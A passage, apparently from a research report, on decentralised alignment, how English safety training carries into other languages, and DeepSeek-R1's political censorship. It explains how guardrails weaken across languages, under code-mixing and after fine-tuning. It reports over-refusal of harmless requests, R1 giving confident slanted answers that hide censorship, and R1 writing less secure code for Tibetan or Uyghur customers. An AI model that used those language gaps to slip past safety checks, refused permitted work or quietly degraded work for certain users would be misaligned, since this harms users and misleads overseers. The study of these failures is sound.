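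Reweighting can only shift the compromise between sites. In the two-site example, minimising the larger of the two losses gives $w = 0$, where both losses are 1. This lowers B's loss from 2.56, but it erases all of A's gain and returns both sites to where they started.

### Keeping each site's judgement separate

In the May 2026 version of the paper by Lu and colleagues, each site trains and keeps its own reward model, and the reward models are never averaged. The sites jointly train a small router that takes a question and an answer and picks the site best suited to judge them. The server's model then writes several answers to a public question, the router picks a site for each, and the chosen site returns a single number. The server trains its model on those numbers while continuing to adjust the router.

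In the main test, three sites each specialised in a different type of question about images: diagrams, printed material such as maps and posters, and the positions of objects. Average accuracy was 80.0% with the method, compared with 69.7% after averaging the reward models and 76.4% for the original model without further training. Averaging did most of its damage at the site specialising in positions, where accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 39.4%, while accuracy on printed material rose slightly.

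Sending each question to the right expert made sense for those sites because they had different specialities, but it would make less sense for the contraception dispute. The router is trained to predict which site an example came from, and its training doesn't distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. If A and B held the same questions and answers but preferred opposite answers, the router would receive identical material from both. Little except the amount each site supplied would then separate them, so the larger site would again have an advantage. Both sites also still share one chatbot, so the site the router doesn't choose gets the other's rule in full.

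Koo and colleagues adapt the chatbot itself to each site. Their method infers a short list of numbers from a site's own comparisons, and that list determines which preferences the model follows. With Gemma-2B and ten evenly split sites, the chatbot won 73% of comparisons on helpfulness and 96% on harmlessness, compared with 52% and 82% when the sites shared one reward model. The method worked nearly as well for sites that had not taken part in training, which only had to supply some comparisons. The comparisons never leave a site, but the server collects the lists and uses them to group the sites, which reveals which side each site is on.

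In the two-site example, the approaches give these results:

| Approach | Value A gets | A's loss | Value B gets | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 2.56 |
| Both sites fine-tune, with a penalty of weight 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.2 | 0.64 |
| Each site in its own cluster | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| All weight on the worse-served site | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate reward models, and the router picks A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

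Clusters look perfect here only because the example has a single number and both sites know exactly what they want. In Kim's experiments, where sites also had to learn to tell answers apart, fine-tuning a shared model worked better.

### The case for decentralised alignment

Alignment here means training a model to behave as people want. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) argue in *Vision Paper* that developers should stop gathering all the preference data for alignment in one place. They propose that institutions train on their own data and exchange only model updates, through a server or directly with one another.

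They begin with privacy and law. A doctor's rating of a chatbot's answer may reveal something about a patient, and data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR limit what a hospital may send abroad. They accept that central training can be lawful, depending on consent and on how the developer handles the data. The argument is sound but covers only what leaves a site. Country B's health ministry could keep every record in the country and still receive Country A's contraception rule with each new version.

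Central data collection over-represents English-speaking, Western and richer people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that federated learning could let a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh contribute without giving up its data. Whether such contributions change the model depends on how much weight each site gets. If B had 1% of the examples in the two-site case instead of 20%, joining would move the shared value from 1 to 0.98 and cut B's loss from 4 to 3.92. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging conflicting preferences "satisfies no client well", and recommend personal adjustments, clusters or mixtures of models instead. They also argue, fairly, that central training does not remove the conflict and usually settles it in favour of the majority.

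Their third argument is that a decentralised system copes better with growth and sabotage, because an attacker at one site can corrupt only that site's contribution. To limit the damage, the server must detect and discount suspicious updates, which can work against honest minorities. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a community with a sincere distrust of medical institutions. Its updates may look just like those of an attacker spreading misinformation, and no existing method can tell the two apart. One common defence uses the median instead of the average. If four of five equal sites have a preferred value of 1 and the fifth prefers −1, the average is 0.6 but the median is 1, so the dissenting site's loss rises from 2.56 to 4. Another idea in the paper is to let a few trusted sites define what counts as a safe update, but the choice of those sites then largely determines whose values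 prevail.

Their own experiment does little to show that decentralised training works as well as training on pooled data. It used a tiny model of 16 million parameters, five simulated sites and 120 comparisons. Training on pooled data reached a loss of about 0.42, and the best decentralised method reached about 0.55. Ordinary federated training stayed close to 0.69, which is where this type of training starts. They attribute this to sites measuring progress against different earlier copies of the model, and synchronising the copies did lower the loss to about 0.62. But synchronising would not help two sites with exactly opposite preferences about the same answers, because their updates would still cancel out. The larger experiments are more encouraging. Kim found cases in which federated training beat pooling the data, as did Lu and colleagues.

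None of this gives a site a say over the combined model. Jiang and colleagues leave open who should control the server, who should check the contributions, and what a community can do if the model harms it. Removing the server would give each site some control, because it would keep its own model and could stop mixing in a neighbour's weights. The researchers concede that this might also leave nobody accountable, and they settle for a small group of institutions that audit the rest.

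### What a site can refuse, and what it loses by leaving

Any site can refuse to send updates. Only a site that runs its own copy of the model can also refuse to install the next version, or fine-tune it after installing it. No site can veto what the others contribute, and a site cannot simply withdraw its own contribution once the server has averaged it into the shared weights.

A small difference in design can affect how fully a site can withdraw its influence. In the February version of the method by Lu and colleagues, sites upload their reward models, so the server could keep using a site's model after the site had left. In the May version, the reward models stay at the sites, and a site that objects can stop answering the server's queries. That ends its influence on later training but does not undo the earlier training.

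In Kim's experiments, sites that fine-tuned the shared model predicted their own preferences better than sites that trained alone from scratch. A site that leaves may therefore do worse on its own, and it misses later corrections, such as a fix for the tenfold dose error. B could install the corrected version and fine-tune away A's contraception rule, which comes in the same weights, but it would then have to check that the dose was still right. In another chapter of Kim's dissertation, on image recognition, a training method that fitted models more closely to each site's data could make them forget categories the site had never seen. A clinic that rarely treats small children could lose the dose correction in the same way without noticing.

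If B leaves, anyone in Country B who still uses the shared chatbot is worse off. Without B's examples, the shared value moves from 0.6 to 1, and these users' loss rises from 2.56 to 4. B has more reason than A to object to the shared model, but its threat to leave is weak because it would lose more accuracy than A by training alone. In the earlier example with random errors and a common goal, a split raises A's expected error from 0.01 to 0.0125 and B's from 0.01 to 0.05.

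## Safety training done in English and used in other languages

Developers do most safety training in English, so a site can accept a shared model with every correction in it and still find that some corrections do not work for its users. In another language, the model may still give the dangerous answer that a correction was meant to prevent. A correction that does take effect may enforce a norm that speakers of that language do not share.

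Both can happen to the health chatbot at once. Suppose the company trains it in English to give the right painkiller dose and to withhold contraception advice from teenagers. In Country B's language, the chatbot might repeat the old dose and still refuse to give the fifteen-year-old contraception advice, the opposite of what B's clinics want. A test that counts only harmful answers would catch the wrong dose but score the refusal as a success.

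Even corrections to plain facts can fail to carry over from one language to another. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers edited facts in a model's weights in English. The edits often didn't carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that presented toxic local products as safe when answering in Hausa. Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, often get less checking too. Language gaps also affect Community Notes, which users write on misleading social media posts.

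### Training one model in twelve languages

The most direct test of whether a fix carries over to other languages is to train the same model in different languages and compare the results. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) did this with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started from versions that no longer refused most harmful requests, to see what the new training added. Their dataset, RefusEU, has more than 4,000 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages, and pairs each request with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. They trained with direct preference optimisation, the method that Arif and colleagues used for the safety patch, and tested each model on 1,400 new requests per language.

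The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model | Tested in | Before training | Trained in English only | Trained in the six larger languages | Trained in all but English | Trained in all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
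| 70 billion parameters | Larger languages | 67.17 | 1.17 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| | Smaller languages | 68.69 | 9.06 | 5.18 | 2.86 | 0.77 |
| 8 billion parameters | Larger languages | 59.77 | 1.76 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| | Smaller languages | 58.99 | 3.29 | 3.85 | 2.89 | 5.98 |

Most of the effect of the English training carried over to other languages. In the larger model, though, English-only training left about twelve times as many harmful answers in the smaller languages as training in all twelve languages did. In Slovenian, 19.8% of answers were harmful after English-only training. Some of the difference between the two methods may come from the amount of data, since the twelve-language run used twelve times as many examples.

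The smaller model did better in the smaller languages after English-only training than after training in all twelve. But English-only training also made it reply in the wrong language more often, and the share of replies in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. This is a reason for caution about the result, because a refusal in English counts as safe even if a Slovak speaker cannot read it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Krasnodębska and colleagues tested as released, answered no more than 2% of harmful requests in any language, but almost always refused with the same English sentence.

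A fix also carries over better from some languages than from others. With equal numbers of examples, the 8-billion-parameter model safety-trained only in English answered 6.2% of harmful requests in Latvian, while the one safety-trained only in Latvian answered 35% in English. Training carried over better between related languages. After training in Polish, the model answered 5.6% of harmful requests in Czech and 19.6% in Latvian. A fix built from complaints in a small language may therefore need more testing abroad than one built from complaints in English.

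Like the safety patch's results on harmful requests, these figures don't measure false refusals, because every request in RefusEU is meant to be harmful. Scores on a general-knowledge exam changed by less than one percentage point.

### Why one request gets through in one language

Commercial models are not consistently less safe in smaller languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations, each pairing a GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek model with a setting for how varied its answers are. They gave each configuration 315 requests in ten languages, repeating each request ten times per language, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses.

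Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the question explained little of the difference, since it occurred in only about 2% of the Grok responses the researchers checked. The models named in the results are mostly small or older, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the pattern may differ in the strongest models of late 2026.

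To separate the possible causes, they used a statistical method from exam marking, which estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. The term $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of handling the request safely in English, $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and $\sigma$ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

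In English, a model with $\theta = 2$ responds safely 88% of the time to a request with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. If $\tau$ is 2 in Swahili and the other language terms are zero, the rate falls to 50%, even though the model has no general problem with Swahili. An average score for the language could hide this gap.

After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps more often involved physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than abstract ones, such as discrimination.

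Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, though a few serious mistranslations produced some of the largest gaps. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated requests and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible. They also looked at 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps, and judged that 12 referred to something foreign to the culture or had lost their threatening sense. That sample is too small to establish culture as a general cause. The speakers rated the test requests, so their ratings do not show how much a company could improve a fix by translating its training examples better.

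In the same study, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 supposedly dangerous requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card online. Refusing these requests still raises a model's safety score, so false refusals may account for part of a good score in any language.

### Looking for the English refusal signal

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside open models in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, instead of grading the models' answers. The models, which have seven or eight billion parameters, are the kind that a clinic or ministry with little money could run itself.

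As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The difference between the average list for harmful English requests and the average for harmless ones is a direction, $r_{\mathrm{en}}$, which earlier research linked to refusal. The same calculation in another language gives $r_{\ell}$. The percentage of the English signal that survives is

$$R = 100 \times \frac{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_{\mathrm{en}}}$$

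Suppose each list has only two numbers, with $r_{\mathrm{en}} = (4, 0)$ and $r_{\ell} = (1, 2)$. Then $R$ is 4/16, or 25%. The model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the other language, but mostly along a direction unrelated to its English refusals.

In the layer reported in detail, $R$ was below 10%, and sometimes negative, for 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Native speakers had rewritten the translated requests with local references, but this barely changed the directions, so local phrasing was probably not the main obstacle. On average, the models gave a standard refusal a probability of about 1%.

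This evidence is correlational, and the models' developers had not specifically trained them for safety in these languages. Some of the models also wrote garbled or repetitive text, especially in Amharic, so poor language skills may explain part of the result. They can't explain all of it, because Mistral answered at least one harmful request in fluent Swahili.

An operator that adapts such a model to its own language can weaken the safety training further. Lemofouet and colleagues describe experiments in which training a model on even harmless examples in a new language had this effect. The safety training is also less effective when people mix two languages in a sentence, which is common in much of the world.

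### An instruction that backfired in Japanese

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports a safety intervention that made behaviour worse in some languages, an effect he calls "alignment backfire". He ran 1,584 simulations, most of them of AI agents talking in groups. Some agents received extra instructions to behave safely, and Fukui scored each group on an index of unhealthy group behaviour, such as suppressing dissent.

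In the first 150 simulations, with ten agents in each group, giving the instructions to more agents lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. A further 1,174 simulations covered 16 languages. The instructions lowered the index, as intended, in eight languages, while in the other eight it rose or did not clearly change. Fukui then tried a second correction, telling agents to think as individuals, but the agents that received it became the main source of the problem.

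The simulations suggest that an instruction which works in English can have a different effect in another language and needs testing there. They do not show that safety training harms Japanese users, because Fukui changed the agents' instructions, not their training, and no people took part. When he repeated the experiment with three families of models, the improvement in English appeared in all of them, but the reversal in Japanese appeared in only one model. He also suggests a link with how far a society accepts unequal power, but the correlation is based on 16 languages and is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

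### Local harms and local value judgements

Researchers need examples from outside English to check whether a fix that takes effect also fits local norms. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) introduced 7,419 harmful requests written by paid native speakers in eight languages. The speakers labelled a harm "global" if people everywhere would recognise it, and "local" if recognising it took knowledge of a culture or its history. One local example asks why the Badjao, an indigenous people in the Philippines, should not receive an education. About a third of the requests were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

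A local harm in this sense differs from a local value judgement. A Norwegian might miss the insult to the Badjao but would probably object to it once somebody explained it. People understand the question of contraception advice for teenagers but disagree about the answer. It is therefore reasonable to apply a fix for the Badjao question everywhere, but not the contraception rule.

Aakanksha and colleagues used such requests to train an eight-billion-parameter model in six languages. One version cut harmful answers by 54.7% and also beat the original model in 71% of comparisons on ordinary tasks. Training only on local harms reduced global harms, those recognised everywhere, by 77.8%, more than training only on global harms did. Native speakers supplied the requests, but GPT-4, an American company's model, chose the preferred answers for training and judged the results.

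Written rules are another possible source of local norms. For *BabelSafe* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues built tests in 13 language settings from 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language, and AI models wrote requests that broke or respected them. Five models then labelled each example, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time. Lemofouet and colleagues list what appears to be an earlier version of *BabelSafe* as ML-Bench.

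The rules loosely reflect what the law requires. The American sources are a voluntary framework and an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the Brazilian and Turkish sources are drafts. Many rules concern a company's duties, such as human oversight, and would not determine what a chatbot may tell a teenager.

The tests also tie each language except French to one place. They pair Spanish with Spain and the EU's AI Act, Arabic with Saudi guidelines, and Portuguese with a Brazilian bill. French has separate versions for France and Canada. DeepSeek-R1's political refusals already vary with the language of the question, but language doesn't reliably show which law applies to a user. A filter that relied on it would apply European rules to a Spanish speaker in Mexico and Saudi ones to an Arabic speaker in Morocco.

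*BabelSafe* measures both kinds of error. The table shows how often four filters caught requests that broke a rule and how often they wrongly flagged requests that did not.

| Filter | Plain requests: caught (%) | Plain requests: wrongly flagged (%) | Subtler requests: caught (%) | Subtler requests: wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67 | 22 | 21 | 2 |
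| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94 | 27 | 72 | 0 |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99 | 6 | 97 | 19 |

The last two filters received the relevant rule with each request, which probably explains much of their lead. BabelGuard, which Zhao and colleagues built, had also been trained on examples from the same collection. Supplying the rule with each request would suit Country B, whose operator could give the filter B's rule on contraception without changing the model's weights. The operator would still have to accept some errors, since BabelGuard wrongly flagged 19% of the subtler harmless requests and caught only 49% of bad answers when it checked answers instead of requests.

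A low rate of false alarms can mislead on its own, because a filter that cannot read a language may flag almost nothing in it. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on harmful and harmless messages with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three authors work at the company Tuteliq.

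### Adjusting the model for each language

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, try to make safety training take effect in each language by changing only the attention heads that matter most for that language. Attention heads are components that control which earlier words the model draws on. To find the most important ones, the researchers give the model simple tasks in the language, such as naming capital cities, with the example answers shuffled. They then restore the normal output of one head at a time and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

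Next, they train a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtract the original weights from the copy's. The difference, $H$, represents what the harmful training changed. They set it to zero everywhere except in the chosen heads, which gives $\hat{H}$, and subtract the result from the original model $M$:

$$\hat{M} = M - \lambda \hat{H}$$

The correction changes about 3% of the parameters, and the setting $\lambda$ controls its strength. In tests on four open models in 12 languages, harmful answers fell substantially in both widely used languages and low-resource ones such as Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. The models largely kept their scores on tests of knowledge and truthfulness, but those tests do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

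The method adjusts where the change is made for each language, but it uses the same definition of harm throughout, taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. If the company applied it to Country A's contraception rule, the rule would probably work better in B's language. A 2026 review by Banerjee and colleagues describes an approach that deals with norms more directly. People from different cultures judged answers on subjects such as religion and migration, and training on their preferences substantially reduced culturally harmful answers.

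### Training from templates

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) describes a way to produce safety training data in many languages at once. The method takes a harmful English request, replaces the words that make it harmful with labelled blanks, and translates the rest. An AI model then fills the blanks with general harmful terms, harmless terms or local names, such as those of real groups and events. The harmless versions can be used to count false refusals on requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. The training data covers 44 languages, and the tests cover 60.

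Before any new training, Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of the harmful English originals but 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama-3.3-70B answered more of the originals (13.0%) than of the translations (5.3%). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 0.4% of the translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen3.5-27B also answered 0.4% but refused 3.5% of the harmless requests, so a model can keep both error rates low.

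The researchers then trained four smaller models, first on example answers and then on preferences. The table shows results on the multilingual test and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Measure (%) | Before | After example answers | After preferences too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Harmful requests answered | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
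| | Mathematics problems solved | 63.3 | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Harmful requests answered | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| | Mathematics problems solved | 80.2 | 72.8 | 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Harmful requests answered | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| | Mathematics problems solved | 83.0 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests answered | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
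| | Harmless requests refused | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| | Mathematics problems solved | 84.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 |

After training, all four models gave fewer harmful answers but became worse at mathematics. The two Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests, while Olmo refused about seven times as many as before. The true rate of false refusals may be lower than the table shows, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. The models improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it included, which is encouraging for communities whose language no developer has collected data for.

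Requests that used local names exposed failures that requests in general terms missed. The two kinds succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that either kind elicited were elicited by both. However, Neuwinger and colleagues gave every version the same harm label as its English original, and AI models wrote and checked the lists of local groups and events. The method could therefore spread Country A's contraception rule in 44 languages, with the names of local clinics included.

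## DeepSeek-R1: Chinese political restrictions in a model used abroad

The political restrictions in DeepSeek-R1, which match Chinese content rules, applied in English, Korean and Farsi as well as in Chinese, whereas safety training done in English often works less well in other languages. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 with open weights in January 2025. The model has 671 billion parameters, and on several tests it matched or outperformed OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when researchers asked in English about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it skipped the reasoning and answered that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times".

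### From a rule for providers to a file of weights

China's rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain that providers must restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Under these rules, a frank answer about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 is a failure that the provider has to correct. A newspaper in Nairobi that runs its own copy of R1 is not bound by these rules, and would probably consider the correction itself a failure.

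A provider can comply with such rules by running a filter on its own servers or by training the model to follow them. Anyone who copies the weights gets the effects of the training but not the filter.

DeepSeek's own service seems to have combined the two. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used the service to ask R1 in Chinese about 646 topics on which the authorities had censored articles. For four topics the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and for eight it returned nothing. For another 72, R1's reasoning addressed the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. The error messages clearly came from a filter. The omissions in the 72 answers could have come from the model's weights or from some further step on DeepSeek's servers.

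Tests on a downloaded copy remove that doubt. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that such a copy of R1 refused 45% of the time when asked to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it had already planned the program in detail. The copy ran without DeepSeek's service, so the refusals must come from the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to Chinese government positions in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

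How the behaviour got into the weights is less certain. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply with the rules, or R1 may have learned the behaviour from state media in its training text. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may also make their models refuse more than the rules require, because allowing too much is worse for them than refusing too much.

### What R1 would not answer

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for questions that R1 censored but other companies' models did not. They drew up a list of 96 sensitive subjects from 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet and archived by the news organisation China Digital Times. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these subjects, and the group found more in two collections of about 85 million posts each from Twitter and Reddit. They kept a question only if R1 censored it and none of three American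 models flagged it as unsafe. That left about 10,030 questions in English.

The safety check was necessary because an older collection of 1,156 prompts about Chinese politics contained many that were dangerous in themselves. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of those.

R1 refused in only 2.7% of the 10,030 cases. In the other 97.3% it gave a stock answer favourable to China. A test that counted only refusals would therefore miss nearly all of the censorship. Users might miss it too, because a confident answer, unlike a refusal, doesn't show them that information is missing.

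Since the group kept only censored questions, the collection does not show how often R1 censors a subject. To measure this, the group had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 subjects, including all 30 on 66 of them. The rate was lower for the Dalai Lama (77%) and the Great Leap Forward (67%). When the group translated the original collection, R1 censored 99.6% of the questions in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. These restrictions weakened in some languages, as English safety training does, but in this case users benefited.

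The restriction applied mainly to direct questions. R1 summarised and translated the deleted articles without any sign of censorship, so a newspaper that used it only for translation might never notice the restriction.

DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the same questions. This suggests that R1's own training added much of the restriction. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference because the group had selected questions that R1 failed to answer.

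### Models trained on R1's answers

Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek released six such models, trained on about 800,000 samples. These models censored their answers to between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions, probably because the samples included few political answers.

A small number of censored answers is enough to pass the restriction on to another model. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of those answers added, the model censored its answers to 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 the figure was 95.5%. It also censored more answers on other Chinese political subjects. Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed, so an operator who checked only those scores would not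 notice the censorship.

Researchers disagree about how censored DeepSeek's own distilled models are. Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the version with 70 billion parameters. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for subjects that the same version refuses and found many, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. The two groups used different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

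A newer test was more reassuring. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's answer stated that there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, while the new model's answer described "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models, though none distilled from Chinese models. Given the effect of 30 examples in the Taiwan experiment, an operator would be wise to check training answers for political content before using them.

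### The same request set in different countries

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported how ten models responded when only the country in a request changed. They wrote 216 political requests in which an ordinary citizen wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. Half asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition or a strike, and half asked for help with research and writing done alone. Half supported a government policy and half opposed one. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows the percentage of requests in English that the models refused.

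| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote a plan for a petition in a Canadian city. It declined to plan the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

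General caution cannot explain such a gap, since the requests were otherwise identical. The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests only to criticise it. This fits earlier research, which found that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together.

The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China. Some of the gap in both groups may reflect user safety, because organising a strike is riskier in Beijing than in Toronto. A broader comparison of how the Chinese and American models handled harmful requests was inconclusive, and the difference disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two of the American models.

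The study could not separate the effects of the models' weights from those of a provider's filter, or show that Chinese regulation caused either effect. But it shows that counting refusals in English is a poor check for political restrictions, because the Chinese models evaded 23% of the political requests made in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% of those made in English.

### Less secure code

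CrowdStrike, which sells security services, tested whether political terms affected work that had nothing to do with politics. It gave 50 programming tasks to a downloaded copy of R1, pairing each task with each of 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the task. It ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 runs. An AI judge rated the security of each program. On a sample of 85 programs that a person had also rated, the judge was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

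Without any description, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike's headline claim that political terms raise the likelihood of severe flaws by "up to 50%" refers to a relative increase. The Tibet result is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline. Each description had 250 runs, so 68 programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate.

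Some of the 121 descriptions would score above the baseline by chance, and the words "industrial control system" may account for part of the rise. But CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. It also describes a website for a Uyghur community that R1 built without a working login check, which left users' data open to anyone. The flaws were less serious when CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead.

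CrowdStrike acknowledges that its explanation of the cause is conjecture. It doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests instead that training in the Party's positions led R1 to associate these names with something bad, which then affected its other work. OpenAI's goblins spread in a similar way beyond the personality they were trained for. If the suggestion is right, a Tibetan charity abroad could receive worse software from R1 without asking it a political question.

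### Perplexity's retrained version

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, tried to remove the restrictions by training R1 further. It published the result in early 2025 as R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. In the model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" with R1's reasoning ability intact.

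According to the company's account in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts first identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier for those topics and used it to find relevant questions that users had given it permission to use. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* reports that the company gathered 40,000 such questions and collected factual answers for the training. Perplexity tested the resulting model on more than 1,000 examples, with people and AI models as judges.

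eWeek describes one before-and-after comparison, a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no forecast. R1 1776 discussed the risk of Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks. For an investment firm, the restriction was a fault in the product whatever the firm thought about Taiwan.

The retraining removed the censorship that Naseh and colleagues had found, since R1 1776 censored none of its answers to their 10,030 questions. It may also have made the answers less accurate. The group compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions with full answers it had managed to get from the original R1. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 protests, which GPT-4.1 marked as false.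 The judges were AI models too, so this is only moderate evidence, but it suggests that retraining can lead a model to give false information where it previously withheld an answer.

Rager and colleagues found a more surprising problem in a compressed copy of R1 1776's 70-billion-parameter version. The copy stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory it needs but leaves at most 256 possible values for each parameter. The uncompressed version refused none of the political topics in the test, while the compressed one refused ten groups of them, often in the same words as DeepSeek's model.

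Rounding is a plausible explanation. If $s$ is the gap between neighbouring values, compression turns a parameter $w$ into

$$q(w) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

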